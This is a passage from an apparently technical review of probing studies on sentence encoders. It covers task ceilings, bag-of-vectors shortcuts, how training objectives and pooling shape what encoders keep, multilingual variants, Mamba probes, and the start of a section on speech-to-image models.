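Distance between words can also be a shortcut. Structural probes, a later method, are designed to recover the links of a parse tree from a network's word vectors. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that these probes are more likely to link words that are closer together in a sentence.

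### How high could a score go?

Conneau and colleagues estimated a ceiling, the highest achievable score, for each task, because a score of 80 per cent is about the best possible if a fifth of the labels are wrong, but leaves room for improvement if 100 per cent is possible. They set the ceiling at 100 per cent for length and word content, since a person with enough time could always find the right answer.

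Five tasks take their labels from the parser: tree depth, top constituents, tense, subject number and object number. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences for each task, and the ceiling is the share that the parser had labelled correctly, which was 85.0 per cent for tense. The ceiling measures the accuracy of the labels, not how well people do the task, although it is listed in the published table as "human evaluation". A probe can exceed it because the probe learns from the parser's labels and may pick up the parser's systematic errors. With a sample of 200, the ceiling also has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way.

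For the three tasks with altered sentences, Conneau and colleagues paid people online to judge whether sentences were acceptable. They collected at least ten judgments for each of 1,000 sentences per task, then kept only judgments from people who were at least 90 per cent accurate on control sentences. This left an average of 12 judgments per sentence for swapped words, 2.9 for inverted clauses and 2.5 for replaced words. The majority judgment was correct for 98.0, 85.0 and 81.2 per cent of sentences, respectively.

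The last two figures come from the votes of two or three people per sentence, chosen because they agreed with the researchers on the control sentences. Some of the changes hardly introduce an error. In "He pulled out the large round onion and saw the amber balm inside", "onion" replaced "cork", but the new sentence is no stranger than the original. People rated 62 per cent of the sentences in the replaced-word task as intact, although only 48 per cent were.

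### What word counts and averages can solve

Safeguards can fail in unforeseen ways, so Conneau and colleagues also ran simple systems on every task. One was a Naive Bayes classifier, which learns how strongly each word goes with each answer and combines this evidence across the sentence. Another was a probe on a bag of vectors. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, along with the estimated ceiling and the score for always giving the most common answer.

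| Task | Most common answer | Word counts | Bag of vectors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 22.7 | 66.6 | 100 |
| Word content | 0.5 | 97.8 | 91.6 | 100 |
| Swapped words | 50.0 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 98.0 |
| Tree depth | 17.9 | 24.1 | 37.1 | 84.0 |
| Top constituents | 5.0 | 41.9 | 68.1 | 84.0 |
| Tense | 50.0 | 77.7 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| Subject number | 50.0 | 68.9 | 82.1 | 88.0 |
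| Object number | 50.0 | 64.0 | 79.8 | 86.5 |
| Replaced word | 50.0 | 38.0 | 54.2 | 81.2 |
| Inverted clauses | 50.0 | 50.5 | 54.8 | 85.0 |

The bag of vectors reaches 89.1 per cent on tense, above the estimated ceiling, although it contains no information about which verb is the main one. It doesn't need that information because the main verb has the same tense as most of the verbs in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences.

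In a simplified example, one component of each word vector is 1 for past-tense verbs, −1 for present-tense verbs and 0 for all other words. Real word vectors spread tense over many components, but the arithmetic is similar. The sentence "She smiled when he said that the train was late" has ten words and three past-tense verbs, so this component of the average vector is 0.3. For "She smiles when he says that the train is late", it is −0.3. A probe that labels a sentence "past" whenever this component is positive gets both right. Keeping "smiled" out of the training targets makes no difference, because its vector still has the past-tense feature, and so do the vectors for "said" and "was".

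The rule fails on "She knows that he lied and stole the money". The main verb is in the present tense, but the two past-tense verbs outnumber it, and the average over the nine words is about 0.11. To answer correctly, the probe would need a vector that distinguishes the main verb from the others. Such cases make up the remaining 4.8 per cent, or about 480 of the 10,000 test sentences. Always choosing the majority tense would therefore score 95.2 per cent, more than any encoder in the 2018 comparison. High accuracy on this task is thus weak evidence that an encoder has identified the main clause. A separate score for those 480 sentences would be much better evidence.

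Subject and object number are less redundant. The target's number is also the majority number in 75.9 per cent of the sentences for subjects and 78.7 per cent for objects. The bag of vectors scores higher than this on subjects, at 82.1 per cent, so it must also use other cues, probably verb forms such as "was" and "were", which agree with the subject.

Conneau and colleagues were more surprised by the top constituents task, where averaged word vectors beat word counts by 26 points. They suggest that word vectors also reflect parts of speech, which hint at a sentence's structure. For example, "How long before you leave us again?" belongs to a class of questions that must contain a word like "how" or "what" and often have an auxiliary verb, and the average can reflect both.

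The length score may have a similar explanation, though nobody seems to have tested it. If words were independent random draws, a linear probe could recover almost nothing about length from an average, yet one reached 54.8 per cent here. Real sentences nearly always end in a single punctuation mark. If the average includes that mark, it contributes one fifth of the total in a five-token sentence and one twentieth in a twenty-token sentence, and a weighted sum of components can detect this difference.

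The three tasks with altered sentences were the most resistant to the average, which scored 50.8 to 54.8 per cent on them. The word counts did worse than guessing on replaced words, which Conneau and colleagues take as confirmation that superficial cues do not reveal the intruder. But one of their safeguards probably caused the low score. No replacement word recurs across the three sets, so if "spoonful" is an intruder in training, it can only be a genuine word in the test. A classifier that has learned to label sentences containing "spoonful" as altered will then be wrong. The score shows that memorising intruders does not help, but it is little evidence about subtler cues.

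### The same vectors in a different ranking

Even when a task has no shortcuts, the experimenter still has to choose a classifier and the amount of training data. In *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) varied both. They scored seven encoders on nine English tasks, six of them from the original ten, using four kinds of classifier and between 2,000 and 100,000 training sentences. Since the vectors stayed the same, the ranking of encoders would ideally stay the same too.

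With a linear probe (logistic regression), the encoders' scores at two different data sizes had an average correlation of about 0.8, though the correlation was about 0.5 for the pair of sizes that agreed least. Linear and MLP probes also agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.79. But Naive Bayes scores had an average correlation of only 0.2 with those of the linear probe, so a researcher who used Naive Bayes could have reached quite different conclusions about which encoder was best.

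Results were most stable with 10,000 or 20,000 training sentences and least stable with 2,000 or 100,000, the standard size. A size counted as stable if its results resembled those at the other sizes, which puts the smallest and largest sizes at a disadvantage because they have the fewest close neighbours. A probe trained on 100,000 examples may also differ from the rest because it detects information that probes trained on fewer examples miss. Eger and colleagues warn against mistaking their "region of stability" for a "region of truth".

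Eger and colleagues also made one answer five or ten times as common as the other. For swapped words, and for a new task on agreement errors such as "They works together", the encoders' scores usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with their scores on balanced data. For subject number and for active versus passive voice, the correlation was typically zero, but they set every correlation with a p-value above 0.2 to zero, which with seven encoders removes anything below about 0.55. Balance therefore probably matters for subject number and voice, but seven encoders are too few to show how much.

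### Other languages

Some safeguards depend on the language. Swapping two neighbouring words nearly always damages an English sentence, but Russian word order is much freer. In *RuSentEval*, Mikhailov, Taktasheva and colleagues (2021) point out that two earlier Russian versions of the task, by Ravishankar and colleagues and by Eger and colleagues, labelled some sentences "altered" that were still acceptable Russian. Their own version swaps only words whose order is fixed, such as a preposition and its noun, so "to school" becomes "school to". In *Empirical Linguistic Study of Sentence Embeddings*, Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska (2019) left the task out of their Polish and English test set.

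Mikhailov and colleagues also removed sentences whose target word could belong to more than one part of speech. A linear probe on the multilingual network XLM-R scored 99.8 per cent on their Russian tense task, against 88.8 per cent on the English task of Conneau and colleagues. Russian may mark tense more clearly, but incorrect labels may also have lowered the English score, which is close to the 85 per cent of labels that seemed correct.

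*IndicSentEval* (Aravapalli, Marreddy and colleagues, 2024), which covers six Indian languages, has unbalanced classes. It swaps words in only about a fifth of the sentences, so a probe that always answers "intact" scores about 80 per cent. That accuracy would be a strong result on the English task.

It is unclear how far a ranking of encoders in one language holds for another. Krasnowska-Kieraś and Wróblewska found that results for English and Polish mostly agreed. Eger and colleagues compared English with Turkish, Russian and Georgian, and found mostly zero or weakly positive correlations. The studies used different encoders and tasks, so the disagreement may not come from the languages.

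How well a simple baseline performs also depends on the language. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, trained probes to tell yes-or-no questions from questions with words like "who" and "what" in seven languages. They compared the probes with classifiers that used only weighted counts of words and word pieces. In Arabic, where a particle can mark a yes-or-no question, the classifiers scored 97.4 per cent and the probes 85.7. The probes scored higher in the other six languages, by 18.5 points in Japanese but by only 2.8 in Korean, where the test set had fewer than 140 questions and the lead amounts to a handful of them. Kokot and Poelman also report the best of the network's twelve layers for each language, which gives the probe twelve chances to beat the baseline.

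### The tasks in 2026

Researchers now mostly apply these tasks to transformers, and often use only some of them. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses French and Chinese translations of four tasks, with new labels where translation changed the answer, for instance by changing the number of words. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, use five tasks to find which layers of a language model hold which kind of information. They class word content and sentence length as surface properties, and swapped words, replaced words and inverted clauses as "higher-order". This puts the swapped-words task, which Conneau and colleagues called syntactic, in the same group as the semantic ones.

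Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026), in *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, dropped the swapped-words and replaced-word tasks because their encoder combines word vectors step by step along a parse tree, and half of the sentences in those two tasks are deliberately faulty, which can mislead the parser. The reason is sound, but dropping them removes two of the three tasks that a bag of vectors cannot solve. The remaining tasks include tree depth and top constituents, on which an encoder that receives a parse tree has an obvious advantage.

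They kept the word content task but left it out of the average score. They call it an outlier because recent language models do worse on it than much simpler systems, and because its 1,000 possible answers make overfitting more likely. Their own encoder does poorly on it, scoring 44 per cent at best. On the other seven tasks, the encoder's best version averages 81.9 per cent, ahead of skip-thought at 77.4 and InferSent, a recurrent encoder from 2017, at 76.3. Including word content reverses the order, with InferSent averaging 78.0 per cent, skip-thought 77.7 and the new encoder's best version 76.8.

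## What syntax and meaning do recurrent text encoders keep, and how does their training change it?

A translation network trains on English sentences paired with, say, French ones, without parse trees, so it can learn English grammar only as a by-product. In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) tested whether it does, two years before Conneau and colleagues published their ten tasks.

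### Translating and copying

One experiment tested whether an LSTM trained to translate English into French encodes grammatical voice, which is active in "The dog bit the man" and passive in "The man was bitten by the dog". The LSTM's encoder read 10,000 other English sentences, and the 1,000 memory-cell values it held after the last word of each were recorded as a vector. A linear probe trained on 9,000 of these vectors correctly identified the voice of 92.8 per cent of the remaining 1,000 sentences. Always answering "active" would have scored 82.8 per cent. When the vectors came from an autoencoder instead, the probe scored 82.7 per cent.

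The autoencoder's vector must still have contained the voice, though, just not in a form that a linear probe could pick up from 9,000 examples. An autoencoder that Shi and colleagues trained on 4 million sentences reproduced its input with a BLEU score of 89, and the reproduced sentence shows whether the input was active or passive. The signal for voice is probably clearer in the translation encoder because translating into French requires the correct active or passive verb form, while copying a sentence requires only each word and its position.

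The main experiment used five LSTMs, each with two layers of 1,000 units. Two translated English, one into French and one into German. Two were autoencoders, one for ordinary sentences and one for sentences with scrambled words. The fifth learned to write out a sentence's parse tree as a string of brackets and labels, and its results served as an upper reference point. None used attention, so the decoder received information about the sentence only through the encoder's final states.

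Probes for voice and tense scored about 95 per cent with the two translation encoders and the parsing network, but barely beat the majority baseline with the autoencoders. Probes for top constituents beat the baseline with every encoder, but were far more accurate with the translation encoders than with the autoencoders. Sentence-level properties, especially tense, were easier to predict from the upper layer, while the current word's part of speech was easier to predict from the lower one. Probes for voice and tense were nearly as accurate with the ten most useful of the 1,000 cells as with all of them.

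The majority baseline is weak, since a bag of word vectors does about as well on tense as the translation encoders of Conneau and colleagues. Their autoencoders also captured tense, scoring 80.0 per cent with last-state pooling and a linear probe, against a baseline of 50. Shi and colleagues could not read tense from an autoencoder, possibly because they trained their probes on about a tenth as many examples, or because their encoders did not start with ready-made word vectors that already reflected tense. The part of the 2016 result that has held up is that translation makes syntax easier to read from an encoder than copying does.

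### Rebuilding the parse tree

A probe that picks one of twenty answers tests very little of a sentence's structure, so Shi and colleagues tried to recover the whole parse tree. They froze each encoder, removed its decoder, and trained a new decoder to write the parse tree from the encoder's final states. The new decoder is a large non-linear network trained on about 8 million parsed sentences, so it could learn a good deal of grammar by itself. They therefore compared each encoder's score with those of the autoencoders and the parsing network, rather than relying on its absolute score alone.

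They scored the predicted trees for 2,416 newspaper sentences on two measures. One was the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted phrases that are correct with the share of correct phrases that the decoder found. The other was edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn the predicted tree into the correct one.

| Encoder first trained to | F1 | Trees with the right number of words | Average edit distance |
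|---|---|---|---|
| Copy scrambled sentences | 46.6 | 818 | 34.4 |
| Copy sentences | 59.4 | 796 | 31.3 |
| Translate into German | 80.3 | 974 | 17.1 |
| Translate into French | 79.3 | 1,093 | 17.8 |
| Write parse trees | 89.6 | 2,362 | 11.5 |

The F1 scores cover only sentences whose trees had the right number of words. For the translation encoders, that is fewer than half of the sentences, and probably the shorter ones. Edit distance covers nearly all the sentences and gives a similar ranking. All five systems produced a tree of the right size for 569 sentences, which averaged 12.5 words. On these, the French encoder's F1 score was 86.6 and the copying encoder's was 70.9.

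The column of word counts shows a limit of the method. The copying encoder must have stored the number of words in a sentence, since its own decoder reproduced sentences almost perfectly, yet the new decoder produced a tree of the right size for only a third of them. A decoder's failure to output a piece of information is therefore no better evidence that the encoder lacks it than a probe's failure to predict it.

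For most error types, the trees from the translation encoders had about twice as many errors as those from the parsing network. The exception was a type in which the main word of a phrase gets the wrong part of speech and the phrase ends up in the wrong place. In one example, the decoder labeled "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, so the tree was missing a prepositional phrase. Such errors were more than 16 times as common with the French encoder as with the parsing network, which made only about 0.06 per sentence. Shi and colleagues concluded that the vectors encode a lot of syntax but not these finer distinctions.

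### One network, different training objectives

Adi and colleagues compared autoencoders with skip-thought vectors, but they could not isolate the effect of the training objective because the networks and the training text also differed. Conneau and colleagues came closer by training the same bidirectional LSTM, with two layers of 512 units and the same fixed word vectors, on each of seven objectives. For reconstruction, translation and parse generation, the English sentences also all came from the proceedings of the European Parliament.

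The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for five of the objectives, with max pooling. "Next sentence" is a version of skip-thought trained on books. "Inference" means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Training objective | Length | Word content | Tree depth | Top constituents | Swapped words | Tense | Subject number | Inverted clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
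| Reconstruction | 99.1 | 17.5 | 45.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 | 86.4 | 87.0 | 71.7 |
| English-French translation | 80.1 | 58.3 | 51.7 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 89.5 | 90.3 | 75.4 |
| Parse generation | 93.3 | 10.3 | 63.8 | 89.6 | 82.1 | 90.9 | 95.1 | 71.9 |
| Next sentence | 66.0 | 35.7 | 44.6 | 72.5 | 73.8 | 90.3 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| Inference | 71.7 | 87.3 | 41.6 | 70.5 | 65.1 | 86.7 | 80.7 | 66.8 |
| Estimated ceiling | 100 | 100 | 84.0 | 84.0 | 98.0 | 85.0 | 88.0 | 85.0 |

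Encoders trained to translate beat those trained to reconstruct their input on every property except length, by 6 points on tree depth and 7 on top constituents. This agrees with Shi and colleagues, and here neither the network nor the English text can explain the difference. However, the gaps are much smaller than those Shi and colleagues found in 2016, and the largest is in word content, which is not syntactic. An encoder trained to reproduce every word scores only 17.5 per cent when the task is to name a word in the sentence. Conneau and colleagues suspect that it stores the words in a form the probe cannot easily read.

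Inference training produces nearly the opposite profile. Its vectors are the best in the table for word content and the worst for tree depth, top constituents, swapped words, subject number and inverted clauses. On most of these syntactic tasks they also score below the same network with random weights, which reaches 46.2 per cent on tree depth and 85.8 on subject number, so the training apparently made syntax harder to recover from the vectors than it was before. Yet the inference encoder did best on most of the practical tasks tested, such as classifying film reviews.

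### Scores above the ceiling

The parse-generation encoder exceeds the estimated ceiling on top constituents, tense, subject number and object number. On object number, it scores 95.1 per cent against a ceiling of 86.5. The ceilings on these tasks reflect mistakes in the Stanford Parser's labels, and Conneau and colleagues used the same parser to produce the trees on which this encoder trained. Its vectors therefore help a probe predict the parser's labels, including the incorrect ones.

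A little arithmetic shows how much copying this implies. If 12 per cent of the subject-number labels are wrong, a probe that always gave the true answer would disagree with the labels on 12 per cent of the sentences. The parse-generation probe disagreed on only 4.9 per cent. It must therefore have repeated the parser's mistake on at least 7.1 per cent of all sentences, or more than half of the mistakes there were. (The 12 per cent is itself only an estimate.)

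Translation encoders also exceed some of the ceilings, although they were never trained on the parser's output. The French encoder is 2.3 points above the ceiling on subject number, which is within the ceiling's margin of error.

Training on parse trees evidently made the encoder more sensitive to word order. On swapped words, the parse-generation encoder beat the translation encoder by more than 8 points. Copying the parser's errors cannot explain this lead, because the labels record what the researchers did to the sentence. Training on trees did not help with meaning, as both encoders scored 73.2 per cent on replaced words and the translation encoder did better on inverted clauses.

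### Taking the last state or the maximum

Pooling changed some scores more than the training objective did. The English-French translation encoder scored 42.4 per cent on tree depth with last-state pooling and 51.7 with max pooling, and its scores on swapped words were 62.3 and 73.7. The inference encoder's word-content score differed even more, at 47.3 per cent with last-state pooling and 87.3 with max pooling. The choice of pooling hardly changed the translation encoder's score on subject number. The two versions of that encoder also translated about equally well, with BLEU scores of 27.3 for last-state pooling and 27.0 for max pooling, so translation quality did not show how much their vectors differed.

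Max pooling probably helps because it lets early words affect the sentence vector directly. If two swapped words at the start of a sentence produce a high value in some component, max pooling puts that value in the sentence vector unless a later value in that component exceeds it, whereas last-state pooling reflects it only if some trace remains after every later step.

The encoder did not necessarily learn to produce such signals through training. On replaced words, the French encoder improved from 52.0 per cent with the last state to 73.2 with the maximum, but the max-pooled network with random weights already scored 73.3, so the whole gain on that task came from the architecture.

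Last-state pooling was usually better only on the length task, where it led by 3.4 points for the French encoder. Conneau and colleagues suggest that keeping such a superficial property could make it harder to learn more useful ones.

### Do encoders give up length to gain syntax?

Conneau and colleagues ran their auxiliary tasks after every pass through the training data. As the translation encoder trained, its accuracy on the sentence-length task fell. They took this as a sign that an encoder tends to forget superficial features as it captures deeper linguistic properties. The idea is attractive because a fixed-size vector has limited room. They also had a second observation to support it.

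That observation came from comparing more than 40 kinds of sentence vector on the auxiliary tasks and on practical ones, such as judging sentiment, classifying questions and rating how similar two sentences are. Vectors that scored well on length tended to do worse on most of the practical tasks. Scores on word content correlated positively with scores on every practical task. Detecting replaced words and detecting inverted clauses, the tasks that seem to need the most understanding, had the next most positive correlations.

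The learning curves do not fit well with the idea that the encoder drops length to make room for syntax. If it did, accuracy on the syntactic tasks should have risen as accuracy on length fell, but most of the syntactic curves flattened early while length continued to decline. Accuracy on word content did continue to rise, but word content is as superficial a property as length. So if the encoder was trading one property for another, it may have been trading length for word content.

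The max-pooled network scored 73.3 per cent on length with random weights and 80.1 per cent after translation training. Since accuracy fell from one training pass to the next, it must have been above 80.1 per cent early on. Training therefore made length easier to read from the encoder at first, then undid part of that gain.

An encoder trained to generate parse trees keeps both sentence length and syntactic structure. Its vectors have the best scores for tree depth, top constituents and swapped words, and they give the correct length range for 93.3 per cent of sentences. The objective requires both kinds of information, because a tree must have the right structure and one leaf for each word. Whether an encoder keeps a property seems to depend on whether its objective requires it, not on how superficial the property is.

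The correlation with practical tasks also has a simpler explanation. Training on reconstruction or parse generation produces the highest length scores and the lowest word-content scores. On the sentence-similarity benchmark STS-B, the max-pooled versions of these two encoders scored 55.1 and 36.1, against 68.8 for English-French translation and 76.6 for inference. They may do badly because word content is hard to recover from their vectors, in which case their high length scores are incidental. Word content certainly helps a lot on such tasks. On film reviews, a plain bag of vectors scored 78.2 per cent, against 76.5 for the max-pooled English-French encoder.

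Encoders that capture deeper properties also do not always get better practical results. Scores on top constituents and grammatical number correlated negatively with scores on several tests of similarity and sentiment. Conneau and colleagues note that people judge two sentences to be very similar if they differ only in whether the object is singular or plural. A vector that clearly separates such sentences is therefore at a disadvantage on a similarity test.

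Later evidence on large transformers at first seems to favour the original idea. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran five of the ten tasks on the successive layers of five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. In the higher layers, length became harder to predict, while swapped words, replaced words and inverted clauses became easier to detect. Both changes happened around the layers where the vectors had their highest intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent numbers are needed to describe their variation. This high-dimensional phase began around layer 6 or 7 of 32 in most of the models, but around layer 17 in OPT, where the sharp drop in length accuracy also came later.

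The two changes happen together, but one need not cause the other. Word content in the same models fell sharply and then rose again in the later layers, probably because the network was preparing to output a word. Accuracy on syntax and meaning stayed high during that rise. If word content can return without displacing syntax, the vectors had room for both. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that would establish a causal connection. One direct test would be to train an encoder with an added penalty for losing information about length and see whether its syntax scores drop.

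### Six target languages

The translation encoders of Conneau and colleagues scored nearly the same whether they were trained to translate into French, German or Finnish. With max pooling, for example, their scores on tree depth ranged only from 50.9 to 52.3 per cent. This similarity may be surprising, because Finnish uses case endings for much of what English expresses with word order.

Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, examined this more closely using 11 million sentences published by the United Nations in English, Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Every encoder read the same English text, so the target language was the only planned difference. With English as the target, the system was an autoencoder. Each encoder was a four-layer LSTM that read from left to right, and the decoders used attention, so no single vector had to encode the whole sentence.

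The probes therefore used the state after each word. An MLP probe predicted the word's part of speech and the labels of its parent, grandparent and great-grandparent phrases in the parse tree. In "The dog chased a cat", the parent of "cat" is the noun phrase "a cat" and the grandparent is the verb phrase "chased a cat". The baseline always predicted the current word's most frequent label, which gives the highest score possible from that word alone.

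All five translation encoders beat this baseline on the three phrase labels, but the autoencoder did not do so consistently. The five translation encoders differed by less than 2 percentage points on each task. They also did well and badly on the same labels, with correlations above 0.98 between any two languages for the phrase labels. Translation quality varied much more, from a BLEU score of 24.9 for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish, although BLEU scores for different languages are not strictly comparable.

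On part of speech, every encoder scored slightly below a baseline that assigns each word its usual part of speech. This gives reason to reconsider the 2016 conclusion by Shi and colleagues that translation encoders capture local syntax. They based it on probes that predicted parts of speech better than always answering "noun" would, which is a much easier baseline to beat.

To see what the encoders relied on, Chang and Rafferty compared the 50 sentences with the most accurate great-grandparent labels and the 50 with the least accurate. The high-accuracy sentences had many words that mark structure, such as the "to" of an infinitive, which appeared in 26 of them and in only 5 of the low-accuracy ones. Sixteen of the low-accuracy sentences, but none of the high-accuracy ones, left out words that would have shown the structure, as "He pronounced the homework finished" leaves out "was". Chang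 and Rafferty conclude that the encoders depend on explicit cues. However, the low-accuracy sentences were also longer, averaging 21.7 words against 9.3, and a longer sentence has more places for an omission. Comparing sentences of equal length would have separated the effect of length from that of missing cues.

Some of the failures occur because the encoders read in only one direction. They often handled "Alex said" followed by a clause, because "said" signals that a clause is coming. When the clause comes first and "said Alex" follows, the network has already produced its states for the clause and cannot revise them.

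Chang and Rafferty also trained LSTMs of the same design directly on the phrase labels. These scored lower than probes on the translation encoders, most likely because they were trained on only about 160,000 labelled words. The two kinds of system made mistakes on much the same sentences (correlation 0.84). A conventional grammar-based parser had a different pattern of errors. It was 7 to 9 points less accurate overall, but 9 points more accurate on the 50 sentences where the translation encoders scored lowest.

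The researchers suggest that recurrent networks are limited in the kinds of syntax they can learn. The parser's 9-point lead over the translation encoders exaggerates the evidence for this, because the researchers chose the 50 sentences on which the encoders scored low, and almost any other system would look better on them. Even the directly trained LSTMs, which were weaker overall, beat the translation encoders by about 3 points on these sentences. The parser's 6-point lead over those LSTMs is more interesting, but it was measured on only 50 sentences.

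Translation can improve without syntax becoming easier to read from the vectors, but a larger vector may improve other things as well as translation. Raganato, Vázquez and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Language-Agnostic Inner-Attention-Based Representations in Machine Translation*, tested several sizes for the fixed-size layer that all the languages in their system shared. Larger layers improved translation, especially of long sentences, and raised accuracy on practical classification tasks. When Conneau and colleagues enlarged their vectors, scores on the auxiliary tasks rose for the inference encoder but not for the English-French one.

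### Mamba and RWKV-7

Current recurrent language models learn to predict the next word from far more text than any of these encoders were trained on. *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?* (Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues, 2024), since extended to newer models, compares 43 language models from 10 families. Seven of the families are transformers, and the other three are Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and RWKV-7, a recurrent network from 2025.

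They reversed the usual direction of the test, starting from the properties of two sentences and predicting how far apart the two vectors lie. The material was 7,700 artificial sentences such as "The woman who sees the girl likes the queen" and "The woman who the girl sees likes the queen", described by 12 features, among them the type of relative clause, its position, and the number and gender of the nouns. For two sentences, let d be the list of differences in these features. The predicted distance is

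√(dᵀ W d)

where W is a grid of learned weights for single features and for pairs of features. Jalouzot and colleagues adjusted W until the predicted distances ranked the sentence pairs as similarly as possible to the real distances between the vectors at the final full stop. They then shuffled the values of one feature and measured how much worse the ranking became. The larger the loss, the more that feature organises the vectors. A probe can miss this, because it may find a property that is readable but accounts for very little of the variation between sentences.

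In many of the models, the type and position of the relative clause mattered most in the middle layers. How similarly two models weighted the features depended mainly on how close together they were released and whether they belonged to the same family, and little on whether they were transformers or recurrent. One layer of a recurrent Mamba model with 790 million parameters had almost the same profile as a layer of Pythia, a transformer with 6.9 billion. A layer at a similar depth in Qwen3, a newer transformer closer to Pythia in size, had a very different profile.

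That similarity suggests that a recurrent model can organise syntax much as a transformer does, but the statistical result for architecture is less informative than it looks. Each model family in the study has only one type of architecture, and RWKV-7 is the only family in its class, so architecture can explain little variation once the analysis accounts for family. The sentences also use only two verbs and a few constructions, and are so short that they barely test the capacity of a fixed-size state.

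*Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) looked for signs of that pressure in Mamba and Pythia. In Mamba, one learned feature responded to parts of web addresses, timestamps and hyphens, while Pythia had separate features for such cases. Mamba may save room by merging minor details of form while keeping the main content intact, but this is only a hypothesis because the evidence is a single pair of matched features.

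Probe results for Mamba also depend on which vector researchers take from the model, as results in 2018 depended on pooling. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, froze a Mamba model with 130 million parameters and compared its raw recurrent state after the last word with the average of its outputs, which the model computes from the state at each step and passes on. They trained MLP probes to judge whether sentences were grammatically acceptable, and scored them with a correlation that is 0 for a probe that always gives the same answer. The probe on the averaged outputs scored 0.253. The probe on the raw state scored 0 because it labelled all 1,043 test sentences "acceptable". A probe on the averaged states of RoBERTa, a transformer of about the same size, scored 0.475.

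Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the raw states of different sentences pointing in almost the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.9999, which gives the probe nearly the same input every time. The vectors must still contain some information about the sentences, because a probe on the same raw state classified the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 50. The differences between sentences are small compared with what all the vectors share, and this probe could use them to classify sentiment but not for the task it failed.

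Preparing the vectors may also have removed information. Mamba keeps 16 numbers for each channel of its state, and Wagh and Singh averaged them into one before training the probe. They also rescaled each vector separately, which leaves the shared direction in place. Subtracting the average vector of all sentences and scaling up the remaining differences would be an easy way to test whether the raw state lacks information about acceptability or holds it at a scale too small for this probe to learn from.

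## What do networks trained to match speech with pictures keep of an utterance?

Speech recognisers usually learn from transcripts how to find words in a recording. Chrupała and colleagues instead trained a recurrent network only to match recordings with photographs. The training data didn't mark where words begin or which sounds they contain. The researchers then tested each of the network's layers with tasks similar to those of Adi and colleagues.

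Gelderloos and Chrupała (2016), in *From phonemes to images*, had tried a simpler version that read phoneme symbols without spaces between words. It passed the symbols through three stacked GRU layers and predicted the picture's features from the top layer's last state. According to *Visually grounded models of spoken language*, word boundaries were easiest to predict from the lowest layer. Similarities between words also followed their phonemes most closely in that layer, but agreed best with people's similarity judgments in the top layer. The 2017 model replaced the phoneme symbols with sound.

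### From sound to picture

The main version of the model receives 13 numbers per acoustic frame, 12 MFCCs and the total energy. Every three frames, a convolution uses learned weights to turn six neighbouring frames into 64 numbers. Its output has one position for every 30 milliseconds, so a three-second caption becomes about 100 positions.

Five recurrent highway layers of 512 units follow, each taking the output of the one below as input. These layers are similar to GRUs, but they make two gated updates at each time step instead of one, and only the first takes in new input. The network also adds each layer's input to its output, so information can pass upwards even if a layer does nothing with it. Attention pooling then takes a learned weighted average of the top layer's states, and this average, scaled to a norm of 1, is the sentence vector.

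The picture side is much simpler. VGG-16, an existing network for recognising objects, turns each photograph into 4,096 numbers, and a single layer of learned weights maps these to a vector of the same size as the sentence vector. Training then adjusts the weights on both sides to reduce this loss:

Σ(u,i) [ Σ(u′) max(0, m + d(u,i) − d(u′,i)) + Σ(i′) max(0, m + d(u,i) − d(u,i′)) ]

Here u is an utterance, i is its picture, and d is the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between their vectors. The first inner sum compares the picture with utterances u′ that describe other pictures. The second compares the utterance with other pictures i′. A wrong match adds to the loss unless it is further away than the right one by at least the margin m.

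Suppose the margin is 0.2 and the caption "a dog on a beach" is 0.3 from its own picture. If a picture of a kitchen is 0.9 from the caption, it adds nothing to the loss. If a picture of a dog in a park is 0.4 from the caption, it adds 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.1, so training moves the caption closer to the beach picture and further from the park picture.

Each photograph has five captions that differ in length and wording, and the network is trained to place all five captions' vectors near the photograph's. The loss therefore favors sentence vectors that leave out these differences.

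Chrupała and colleagues trained one network on human speech from Flickr8K, a set of 8,000 photographs whose captions people had read aloud. This network had four recurrent layers of 1,024 units. They trained another on synthetic speech, which they made by running the captions of the much larger MS COCO collection through Google's text-to-speech system. The system used a single voice, with no background noise or changes of tempo.

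The synthetic-speech network ranked the right picture in its top ten for 44 per cent of captions, and the human-speech network, trained on Flickr8K, did so for 25 per cent. Comparable networks given the captions as text reached 57 and 49 per cent, so using speech instead of text lowered the score much more on Flickr8K. Chrupała and colleagues attribute this to Flickr8K's smaller size and more variable speech, but this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

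The speech network did have an advantage on misspelled captions. The text network did not recognize the word "birtd" and returned an irrelevant picture for "a yellow and white birtd is in flight", while the speech network ranked the right picture first. The speech network also did better on some very long captions. For one of 36 words, it ranked the right picture second, while the text network ranked it 470th. The text network used its last state as the sentence vector, whereas the speech network used attention pooling, which Chrupała and colleagues suspect helped it pick out the key fragments.

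### Length and word presence

To compare the layers, Chrupała and colleagues averaged each layer's states over time and scaled the result to a norm of 1. They also tested the sentence vector and the average of the input frames.

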